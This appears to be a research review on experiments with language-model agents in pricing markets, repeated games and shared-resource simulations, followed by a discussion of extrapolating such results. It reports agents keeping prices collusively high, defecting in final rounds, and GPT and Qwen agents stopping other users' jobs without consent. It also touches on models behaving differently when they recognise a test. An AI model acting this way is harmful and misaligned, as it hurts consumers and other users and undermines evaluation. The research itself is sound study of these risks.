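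If both firms charge k steps above cost, each earns k/2 for every unit sold in the market. A firm that undercuts by one step gets all the sales and earns k − 1 per unit. Undercutting is more profitable when k − 1 is greater than k/2, or when k is above 2. The competitive prices are therefore 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126, which are zero, one and two steps above cost.

The researchers first tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings, including each with itself, for ten million periods. Prices ended at the competitive level in 25 of them. The other three all involved UCB, which favours prices it has tried less often, or PPO, the method Yasir and colleagues used for their stag hunters. When UCB played against itself, prices stayed near the ceiling. The seven algorithms did not include Q-learning, which produced the older results on collusion.

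Bichler and colleagues then tried Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two kinds of set-up. In one, modelled on Fish and colleagues' design, the agent sees the raw record of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices, and names one price each period. Two such agents kept prices high, and consumers got only 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. In the other, the agent sees a summary of how each of its own prices has performed, but not its rival's prices. Every 25 periods it sets a probability for each of 21 possible prices, and the program uses those probabilities to draw a price each period. Two of these agents soon moved to the competitive prices, and consumers got 95 per cent of the gains.

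A possible problem with this comparison is that Bichler and colleagues picked the 25-period set-up partly because it came close to equilibrium when it played against itself, so its competitive prices are less surprising. But they also picked a 50-period set-up for its high profits and prices, from the candidates that passed a check on how well they learned. This set-up used the same profit-oriented instructions as the raw-history agents, and its prices became competitive too.

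To find out which feature made the difference, the researchers returned to Calvano and colleagues' market and changed the raw-history agent one feature at a time, with five runs for each version. The information the agent saw affected prices more than the form of its answer did. Prices stayed near the monopoly level when the agent chose from a fixed list of prices, and also when it set a distribution. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the raw record with a summary cut the rise above the competitive price roughly in half. With both changes the price fell further, and in the full 50-period set-up it was only 13 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price.

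The agents' notes fit this explanation. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the notes discussed the rival's behaviour when agents had raw records and visible rivals, whichever form the answer took, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they had summaries and hidden rivals.

Hiding rivals' prices doesn't guarantee competition. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the raw history with one that saw summaries but made a new decision every period. When the second agent could see its rival's prices, both kept their prices near the ceiling of 0.36. When it couldn't, prices rose and fell in cycles and averaged about 0.26, still twice the highest competitive price. The second agent could tell from its own sales that high prices were working. The researchers ran each pairing only once.

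Bichler and colleagues also offer some evidence on whether a firm would gain by using a language model. Over 2,000 periods, the 25-period agent earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two firms' joint profit against each of four standard learners, mostly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. A firm may therefore have good reason to adopt a language model even if prices never become collusive. The raw-history agent did badly against a learner that used its rival's visible prices to work out what every other price would have earned. In a single run, that learner priced just below the agent's high price and took 71 per cent of the joint profit.

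### Markets with several companies' models

Competing firms may well buy pricing tools built on different companies' models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied this in a four-firm version of Calvano and colleagues' market, using one of the cheapest models from each of four companies. The firms ran four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each of the four models. Lee ran each of the 11 possible combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run.

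When all four firms used the same model, the results varied widely by model. Claude agents earned 79 per cent of the possible gain over competitive profits, Gemini agents 72 per cent and DeepSeek agents 24 per cent. GPT agents gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. By the same measure, the four sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiment would have earned about 57 per cent if they had all charged their average price. We can therefore predict little about how well language models collude from the number of sellers alone.

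Mixing the models didn't generally reduce collusion. Markets with Gemini agents were more collusive than we would expect from the single-model results, because Gemini started and settled at the highest prices. Markets with Claude agents were less collusive, because Claude started lower and followed its rivals' prices down. Only the market with one copy of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT agents out of four were enough to stop prices from settling in any market.

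Gemini was the model that raised prices, but in mixed markets DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's rivals priced a few cents below it, and once the market had settled, Gemini matched a new price cut with its own only about one time in five. Lee compares this with price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price up and its followers take the sales. This is hard to call collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, because a leader that rarely punishes undercutting gives its rivals little reason to stop.

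### One design behind several results

Fish and colleagues, Garra, Keppo and colleagues, and Lee all found prices above the competitive level, using models from several companies. All four studies used Calvano and colleagues' demand formula. In nearly all their experiments, the agents saw a period-by-period record of their rivals' prices, carried their own written plans forward, and set one price each period. Garra also reused Fish and colleagues' prompts, and Lee shortened one of them. When Bichler and colleagues changed the record, prices fell even though the model was the same. If high prices depend on showing the agents that period-by-period record, the four studies share the assumption that decides the outcome, and their agreement supports a general claim about language models much less than four independent results would.

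Changing the prompt is the easiest robustness test to run, and its results don't carry over reliably either. When Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid collusion, the prices set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the prompt lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Lee describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose quantities instead of prices, and prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it.

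These results apply to specific deployments, where a deployment is a model together with its prompt, memory, the information it sees, the format of its answers and the rivals it faces. They show that some deployments keep prices high without any instruction to do so. To support the claim that language models tend to collude, researchers would have to vary all of these features, preferably over the range that firms use. A competition authority investigating one firm would have less to test, but it would still need the firm's whole pricing system and several kinds of rival to test it against.

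## Language models in the prisoner's dilemma and in shared fisheries

Two firms that keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. In most other experiments with language models, researchers hope for cooperation, and the results seem to conflict. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reported that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas than people do. But in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), groups of language models shared a stock of fish, and most of the models used it up in the first month or two.

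### Ten rounds with the same partner

A year earlier, GPT-4 had looked unforgiving. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against one another and against simple programs. In a prisoner's dilemma, one program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the first round. The result was the same when the researchers changed the order or names of the options, or expressed payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points.

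GPT-4 played differently depending on what it was told about its partner. When the researchers described the program's plan in advance, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points against a partner that won't retaliate. When they told it only that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again in the third round. Akata and colleagues scored the models by points, so they describe GPT-4 both as good at this game and as unforgiving and selfish.

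Those models are now outdated, and newer ones differ widely from one another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers and found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas, so some models are "nicer than humans" while others cooperate far less. A developer's newer models may also differ sharply from its older ones. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3.

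Some of the range may come from differences in the models' opponents. Opus 4.6 and eight other large models played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, and only once per combination. The other 16 models, most of them smaller, also played each other. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its smaller ones, which Affonso takes as a sign that cooperation rises with capability, but the two groups faced different opponents. The OpenAI and Google comparisons don't have this problem, because all four models were among the 16.

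An average cooperation rate also does not show when a model defects. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and stayed above 54 per cent up to the ninth, but it never cooperated in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in 20-round games among Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, whose behaviour ranged from cooperating to the end to regularly defecting in the last round.

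De Melo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in a longer game. It cooperated on 43 per cent of its moves there, but had nearly always cooperated in Li and Shirado's single-round game. Half of its partners in the longer game used a strategy that exploits cooperators, so neither result shows how cooperative the model really is.

### Five fishermen and a lake

Piatti and colleagues' environment, GovSim, has five copies of a model play fishermen on a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month goes as follows:

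1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The program carries out all the catches at once and announces who took what.
3. The agents discuss the situation in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch anything more. Otherwise the run continues for 12 months. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

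The agents can catch 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 each, and the stock will recover completely. If each takes 15, only 25 tons remain. These double to 50, and the sustainable catch for the next month falls to 5 tons each. If each takes 20, the lake is empty before the agents' first discussion.

The researchers ran each model five times in each version, or 15 times in all.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
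|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Eight others | 0 of 15 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

This is consistent with the finding that some models of that time cooperated readily in the prisoner's dilemma, because GovSim also tests planning. Five agents that each take 10 tons a month end up with 120 tons each, but if each takes 20 in the first month, the fishery collapses and they get no more. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to hold back if it expects the others to do so. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that were better at working out the sustainable limit also survived longer. Bad arithmetic may therefore explain many of the collapses better than greed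 does.

Without discussion, the stronger models overused the resource by 22 per cent more. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

Piatti and colleagues also tried universalization, an idea from moral philosophy that means asking "What if everybody does that?" before acting. They added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Runs then lasted four months longer on average. Moral reasoning may explain the improvement, but the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which alone might have been enough to help models that couldn't calculate it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by stating the limit without mentioning what everyone else does.

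### The same problem with trash

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery simulation with eight of the original models, running each three times. The same models passed and failed as before. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted all 12 months, while GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the Llama models failed within two. The study also tested groups that mixed different models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents could persuade a greedy GPT-4o-mini agent to catch less and so prevent the fish stock from collapsing, but when two DeepSeek-V3 agents shared the lake with three GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock collapsed in the first month.

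Curvo and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that, instead of catching fish, the agents shared a house in which trash piled up. Each agent had to decide how much trash to remove, at some sacrifice to itself. The researchers describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent, but eight of 11 models lasted 12 months in every run of the trash version, and only three did in every run of the fishing version. They suggest that models, like people, may go to more trouble to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed that the agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as people do with household chores. Whatever the reason for the difference, a study that used only the trash version would have reported much better results for the same models.

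More recent models also manage the fishery better. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a similar fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of 40 runs. Rehm's agents also had to eat seven units of fish a round or leave the game for good, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. When Rehm lowered the lake's capacity until it could no longer feed five agents, the figure dropped to 20 per cent. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested another variant, in which four agents shared a pool of money. Agents with equal power kept the pool near its maximum, but it collapsed earlier and more often as power became less equal.

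### Groups of 64, and agents with different users

GovSim has only five agents, partly because every agent has to read what all the others do and say. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having each model write strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies in words and then turned them into short programs. The researchers asked for half of the strategies to be selfish and half to serve the group. They then simulated 512 users who played in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy the model and attitude of users who were earning more.

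| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

On this scale, 0 per cent is the worst total the group could get and 100 per cent is the best. In groups of 64, over 80 per cent of users ended up with selfish strategies in all three games.

Much of the difference follows from the payoffs. In the public goods game, a player can keep 1 point or contribute it. Each contributed point becomes 2, split equally among the group, so a contributor gets back 2/n points in a group of n. A contributor therefore gets back 0.5 points and loses 0.5 in a group of 4, but gets back about 0.03 and loses about 0.97 in a group of 64. Users who copy high earners will stop contributing faster in the large group, whichever models wrote the strategies. The experiment supports a conditional claim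 about imitation in large, anonymous groups. It is much weaker evidence about what the models would do without instructions to be selfish, and Willis and colleagues present their results as signs of risk rather than predictions.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests agents in settings closer to everyday work, with ordinary tasks and tools. Each agent serves a different user, and the users' requests compete for something they share. In one setting, researchers' agents draw on a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents try to get their code into a shared project before a deadline. In others, agents for urgent patients compete for appointments at a fully booked clinic, and personal assistants arrange group meals and trips. The paper compares these teams with a single coordinator that serves every user.

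| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

The first two rows give the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row gives the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In the group bookings, the coordinator granted a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

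Hardly any of this looks like defection in a prisoner's dilemma. As the teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group bookings, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for the agent to read it before ordering. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them unchanged fixed 46 per cent.

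GPT and Qwen agents acted aggressively, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, so anyone who judged cooperation by the group's score alone would have given these agents credit for interfering.

The benefit of messaging depended on the setting. With the computing budget, Opus 5 teams reached 30 per cent of the best possible value when they could send messages and only 7 per cent when they couldn't. At the clinic, though, teams without messaging did as well as teams with it, or better, for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. They still had shared patient notes, which may have been enough.

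### When the average matches and the behaviour doesn't

Researchers also use language models as stand-ins for people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had an unusually good way to check this, because an earlier experiment had put hundreds of people on two networks and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours. The researchers put language models in the same positions with the same payoffs: T = 10, R = 7, and nothing for P or S. (Since P equals S, this is a borderline case of the prisoner's dilemma.)

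The nine open-weight models tested on the grid produced very different levels of cooperation. The rest of the study used Llama 4 because it came closest to the human average. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had. The table gives the average share of cooperative moves, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
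| Grid, same neighbours throughout | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, same neighbours throughout | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, new neighbours every round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, new neighbours every round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The averages are fairly close, but the researchers had chosen the model for that reason. In three of the four rows, the Llama 4 agents varied much less than the people did. Their spread was closest to people's on the uneven network with lasting neighbours, but even there, identical biased coins would have matched the distribution of individual people better than Llama 4 did. The agents also responded to their neighbours differently. On the grid, after an agent had defected, the link between its neighbours' cooperation and its own next move was the opposite of the link found in people.

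Many different rules can produce the same average cooperation rate, so we can't predict from the average alone how a population will respond to a change such as expelling its least cooperative players. Suppose one population has 40 players who always cooperate and 60 who never do, while in another all 100 players cooperate at random 40 per cent of the time. Both have a cooperation rate of 40 per cent. If we expel the 30 least cooperative players from each, the rate in the first rises to 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent. In the second it stays at about 40 per cent, because the expelled players had cooperated less than the others only by chance.

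The table shows something like this. On both networks, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with lasting neighbours than with changing ones. This agrees with the direction of the effect in Axelrod and colleagues' simulation, although the effect is far smaller. Llama 4 agents cooperated 5 points more with lasting neighbours on the grid but 5 points less on the uneven network. The Llama 4 figures may be noisy, but anyone who had used them to predict how lasting partnerships affect people on the uneven network would have got the direction wrong.

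Too little variation between simulated individuals seems to be a common problem. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies that simulate people with language models. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked how much individuals varied, and most of those found less variation than among people. Some group patterns don't depend on individual differences. Schelling's coins, for example, were all alike and still produced segregation. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers report the variation and, where it is too small, claim only broad group patterns.

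### Tilli's objections

Cecilia Elena Tilli thinks that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she argues that the settings are too simple and that the models are sensitive to framing, already know the classic games, pursue goals weakly, and may recognise that they are being tested.

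Simple games make it easy to say what counts as cooperation, but they leave out many ways cooperation fails. A player in a prisoner's dilemma cannot overlook a message, for example, the way Paliskara and colleagues' agents did. Tilli points out that in complicated settings, it is hard to tell an uncooperative agent from one that is bad at the task. This problem arose even within GovSim, where models did worse with the pasture and the river than with the lake. Piatti and colleagues suspect that the agents struggled to keep track of two quantities instead of one.

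The evidence on framing is the strongest. When the scenario involved trash instead of fish, most of the models that had failed succeeded. Ye and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's layout could greatly change a model's cooperation rate. Rehm found an even larger effect by asking agents to vote on a law that would permanently remove one member of the fishery. When the law removed the voter itself, approval ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent depending on one added sentence. Appeals to the community raised approval, while saying that the removed agent would die lowered it.

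Models' familiarity with the games is harder to rule out. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two options green and brown so that models would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. Akata and colleagues used neutral letters, but a model can still recognise the game from its payoffs under either set of labels.

These problems weaken general claims about a model the most. A company that wants to know how its agent will behave under its own prompt can test it with that prompt. Sensitivity to other wordings then matters less, unless the prompt changes.

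### Do models still pursue goals weakly?

An agent that isn't competent enough to pursue its goal may cooperate by accident, and Tilli worries that such accidents could falsely reassure us. Many models in 2023 and 2024 lacked that competence. In GovSim, most models caught about 20 tons per agent out of a possible 120. De Melo and colleagues found that their older models didn't cooperate reliably even in a harmony game, where cooperating earns more whatever the partner does.

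The newer models almost always cooperated in the harmony game, and Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the tenth round also looks like it knows how to collect points. So weak goal pursuit is no longer a good general explanation of cooperation in short games with stated payoffs. But a competent model can also give observers false reassurance. Anyone who had watched Gemini 3 Pro for only the first nine rounds would have thought it a fairly dependable partner. It is also unclear why Opus 4.6 keeps cooperating at the end. Affonso suggests that it treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that it may just not reason backwards from the last round.

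In longer tasks, the objection still applies to some models of late 2026. Nine out of ten Sonnet 5 agents in the teams of 16 never acted, although their users had given them jobs to run. An agent that doesn't use its share of the budget leaves more for everyone else, but that doesn't make it generous. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had every fact they needed and still booked the patient for a later day.

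### Models that recognise a test

Tilli cites five papers from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, including Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. She thinks the risk is especially high in simulations that look nothing like the work language models currently do. Five fishermen who report their catches to the tenth of a lake would be a good example, as would a two-by-two table of points.

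Recognising a test could make a model look more or less cooperative. The model might cooperate more than it otherwise would if it thinks someone is checking whether it behaves well, but it might defect if it takes the prompt for a game theory exam question and gives the textbook answer. Neutral names for the options don't solve this, because a model can fail to recognise the prisoner's dilemma and still realise that it is in an experiment. Paliskara and colleagues' settings, with their files, calendars and shopping carts, are probably harder to identify as tests, but a model might still do so.

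### Measuring the agent instead of the game

Tilli proposes that researchers study separate properties of agents instead of watching whole games. They would need to find out how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and measure how strongly a given agent has it. Her list covers what motivates an agent, how well it understands itself and others, how it communicates and keeps commitments, how it treats social norms, and how well it reasons about strategy. It includes spite, honesty about commitments, willingness to punish those who break norms, and how easily others can exploit the agent. She separates capabilities from propensities because an agent that can deceive may not tend to do so.

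The main advantage is that researchers can test one property with many different tasks. If an agent keeps its promises when negotiating, sharing a calendar and playing a card game, the result is unlikely to depend on the wording of one prompt. Some of these tasks may also be harder for the agent to recognise as tests.

We can try this out with Affonso's figures. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner had defected. Suppose that these two numbers describe it fully and that it always cooperates in the first round. If two copies play each other and x is the chance that either cooperates in one round, then the chance in the next round is

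0.928x + 0.045(1 − x)

Starting from x = 1, this gives 0.93 in the second round, 0.86 in the third and 0.59 in the tenth, with an average of 76 per cent. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time after cooperation and 1.0 per cent after defection. Against GPT-5 Nano, the same calculation gives Opus 4.6 an average of about 15 per cent. Because one model's measured reciprocity predicts such different cooperation rates with different partners, a single cooperation score means little unless we know who the partners were.

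Tilli has doubts about her own proposal. If researchers omit an important property or define one badly, earlier results may lose their value. Many of the listed properties overlap, and an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. She also expects current models' motives to come mainly from training them to be helpful and harmless, so we may learn little from them about future agents with other purposes. Her preferred example of research on a single property is the effect of universalization in GovSim, but the sentence added in that experiment also contained the answer. Isolating a property is evidently difficult.

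She would therefore keep whole-scenario tests as a check on predictions. Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies in Affonso's study, so a match between it and GPT-5 Nano would test the 15 per cent figure. A later version of the proposal, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when agents interact.

The case for whole scenarios is stronger than Tilli makes it, because they can also reveal failures that nobody thought to list. A test of one Sonnet 5 agent alone would not have shown that most agents stop taking part when there are 16 of them. The late messages in the group bookings depended on when the software delivered messages and when it allowed an agent to pay, so they weren't a property of any agent.

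## Carrying a result from an experiment to the world

Agents running on another company's software might not miss messages the way Paliskara and colleagues' agents did, so we can't assume the result holds there. Inferring that an experiment's result also holds in another setting is called extrapolation. Trott thinks many of the challenges in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation (*Escaping the extrapolator's circle*). Philosophers have mostly studied extrapolation in medicine and economic policy, where people have acted on experiments and then found out whether the results carried over.

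### From "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us"

*Will this policy work for you?* (Cartwright, 2010) describes a World Bank-funded nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that combined food for children with health care and lessons for mothers. Malnutrition fell, and the Bank's evaluators attributed half to three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. A project in Bangladesh then copied the design. After six years, malnutrition was as common where the project ran as where it didn't, although carers in the project areas knew more about nutrition.

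Cartwright separates three claims that people often run together: a policy works somewhere, it works in general, and it will work for us. A randomised experiment can establish only that the policy works somewhere. To show what is missing, she writes the causes of an outcome like this:

Y(u) = α(u) + β(u)X(u) + W(u)

Here u is a person, Y(u) is the outcome for that person, and X(u) is how much of the policy they get. α(u) is a starting level, and W(u) covers causes that act separately from the policy. β(u) is the policy's effect on that person, which depends on whatever else the policy needs to work. An experiment measures the average of β in the group it studied, and another group may have a different average. Suppose that lessons about nutrition add 2 kilograms to a child's weight if the mother decides what the child eats, and nothing if she doesn't. The average gain is then 1.6 kilograms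 where 80 per cent of mothers decide and 0.4 kilograms where 20 per cent do, even though the same causal law holds in both places.

Besides a shared law and the right supporting factors, Cartwright requires an unbroken chain of causes from the policy to the outcome. She also requires that what people do in the new place be an instance of what the law mentions, and the Bangladesh project failed on this point. Families often gave a child the project's food instead of the usual meal, which went to someone else, so the child got no extra food. Men did the shopping, and in some households the mother-in-law was in charge, so teaching mothers was not the same as teaching the people who decided what children ate. It may well be true in both countries that children do better if they get extra food and the people who control it understand nutrition.

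In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), Cartwright reduces these requirements to two. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and some individuals in the new place must have all the supporting factors.

Much of the dispute about pricing programs is over supporting factors, such as whether rival firms use the same algorithm and settings, or whether a language model is given its rivals' past prices. An authority can check these conditions in a given market more easily than it can decide whether a toy market is realistic as a whole. It is harder to tell which real decisions a choice in an experiment represents. Li and Shirado's models gave away points or kept them, but a model that keeps its points might still agree when a supplier asks for more time to deliver.

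### Comparing mechanisms where they are likeliest to differ

If we had to know the whole mechanism in the target before we could rely on an experiment, we wouldn't need the experiment. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle. Daniel Steel tried to escape it in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) with a method called comparative process tracing. In *Comparative process tracing*, a review of the book, Russo (2009) explains that researchers first work out the steps from cause to effect in the experimental system, then compare that system with the target at the steps where the two are most likely to differ.

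Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that causes cancer in several kinds of animal, though not equally in all. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, a major cause of the same cancer, so their records alone couldn't show that the poison was the cause. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes how Steel looks for bottlenecks, stages close to the outcome that any effect has to pass through. If the poison does the same thing at such a stage in people as in rats, we don't have to compare the earlier stages, because any difference that mattered would show up at the bottleneck.

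The method can show the direction of an effect but not its size. According to Steel's theorem, if every route from the poison to cancer in rats works in the same direction, the poison also promotes cancer in people, as long as the mechanism is unblocked in at least some of them. Russo adds that this still doesn't identify the mechanism in people, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of outcomes.

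Khosrowi also points out that in the aflatoxin case, both the suspected cause and the outcome had already occurred in the target, and the question was whether the first had produced the second. But policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something nobody in the target has experienced yet. Khosrowi argues that statistics about the target can't show whether the mechanisms are similar enough to make that prediction, and suggests adding qualitative evidence.

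Most questions about AI agents call for predictions of this sort. Calvano and colleagues proposed testing firms' own pricing programs in simulation. Those tests would provide information about part of the target, although the rivals and customers would still be simulated.

Before Steel, the philosopher of economics Francesco Guala argued that extrapolation depends on mechanisms, but that any claim that a result carries over remains an empirical hypothesis. Steel objected that Guala didn't specify where or how to compare the mechanisms. In *Extrapolation, analogy and comparative process tracing* (2010), Guala called Steel's account the best available. He saw it as a more detailed version of reasoning by analogy, and thought that some extrapolations may not need process tracing.

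Both philosophers discuss the American government's auctions of broadcasting licences. Researchers tested several sets of rules in laboratories, the government adopted one of them, and the real auction in 1994 went as the researchers expected. It probably helped that auction organisers write the rules, so they can make the real auction resemble the experiment. A company that deploys AI agents can do something similar by keeping the prompt, memory and number of agents it tested, but it has no such control over its rivals' agents.

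### What stands for what in a toy model

A shipbuilder wants to know how much power a ship will need, and drags a 1:100 model of it through a tank of water. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, use this example to show that we can't simply read off a target's features from a model. The two hulls make the same pattern of waves only if their speeds V and lengths L satisfy

V(model) / V(ship) = √( L(model) / L(ship) )

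The test speed scales with the square root of the model's scale, so a 1:100 model of a ship that will sail at 20 knots needs a test at 2 knots. At these matching speeds, wave resistance is proportional to the weight of water each hull displaces. The ship is a hundred times as long, wide and deep as the model, so it displaces about a million times as much water and meets about a million times the wave resistance. A builder who multiplied the model's resistance by only a hundred would fit an engine that was far too weak. Friction follows a different formula, so the builder has to calculate it separately.

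Nguyen and Frigg call a rule that converts features of a model into features of its target a *key*. In their account, users take the model to stand for a target, pick out some of the model's features, convert them with the key, and ascribe the resulting features to the target. The target may not actually have those features. Each field has to work out its own keys from theory and measurement, as naval engineers did, so philosophy can't supply them.

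Experiments with AI agents rarely come with a rule for converting their results into real-world predictions. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, Q-learning agents earned 85 per cent of the possible gain over competitive profits, but no one has a formula that converts this into a figure for airline tickets. Without one, it is easy to make the mistake of assuming that the number carries over unchanged.

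A key can also be deliberately vague. Nguyen (2019), in *It's Not a Game*, argues that toy models can represent real systems accurately if we interpret them loosely, giving up precision for generality. On this reading, we can infer from Schelling's coins that a city whose residents mildly prefer neighbours of their own group is *susceptible* to segregation, not that it will become segregated. Similarly, we might infer from Calvano and colleagues' results that a market in which all the firms use Q-learners is susceptible to high prices.

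The claim that real markets are susceptible to algorithmic collusion is stronger than the claim that such collusion is possible, because it describes a lasting feature of those markets. It is weaker than the claim that they tend toward collusion, because a susceptible market may never experience it, just as a breakable cup may never break. A susceptible market may also have high prices for some other reason, such as a cartel among the managers. We need evidence from real markets to find out whether the susceptibility exists and whether it explains the prices we observe.

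### Margins at German petrol stations

Some of that evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no record of which stations adopted it or when. They inferred adoption from structural breaks, which are abrupt, lasting changes in aspects of a station's pricing that the software should affect, such as how often the price changes. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method mostly detected adoption.

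Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead. A station might adopt the software because its local market was changing, and that change might also affect its margin, the price of petrol minus its cost. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrumental variable, something that influences a station's adoption but shouldn't affect its margin in any other way. When a head office signs up for the software, its stations become more likely to adopt it, even those whose local conditions gave them no special reason to.

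An earlier draft by Assad and the same co-authors gives these estimates:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Station with no local competitor adopts | No increase |
| Station with local competitors adopts | 9% higher |
| Two stations, only one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | 28% higher |

Stations without competitors are the most useful comparison. If the software raised margins just by predicting demand better, it should have helped these stations too, but their margins didn't rise. In markets with two stations, margins rose only when both adopted the software, so the increase probably came from how the two stations' prices responded to each other.

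Steel designed his method for cases like this one, in which both adoption and higher margins have already occurred. The simulations offer a possible mechanism, in which two programs learn to respond to price cuts in a way that makes undercutting unprofitable. Whatever a program does internally, this mechanism can work only through the price its station charges after a rival's cut. That response is a bottleneck, and researchers can compare it with the simulations without access to the software. If stations with the software cut their prices after a rival did and then gradually raised them again, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did, the simulated mechanism would become more plausible. This pattern still wouldn't show that the programs had learned the response, because a programmer can write the same response by hand.

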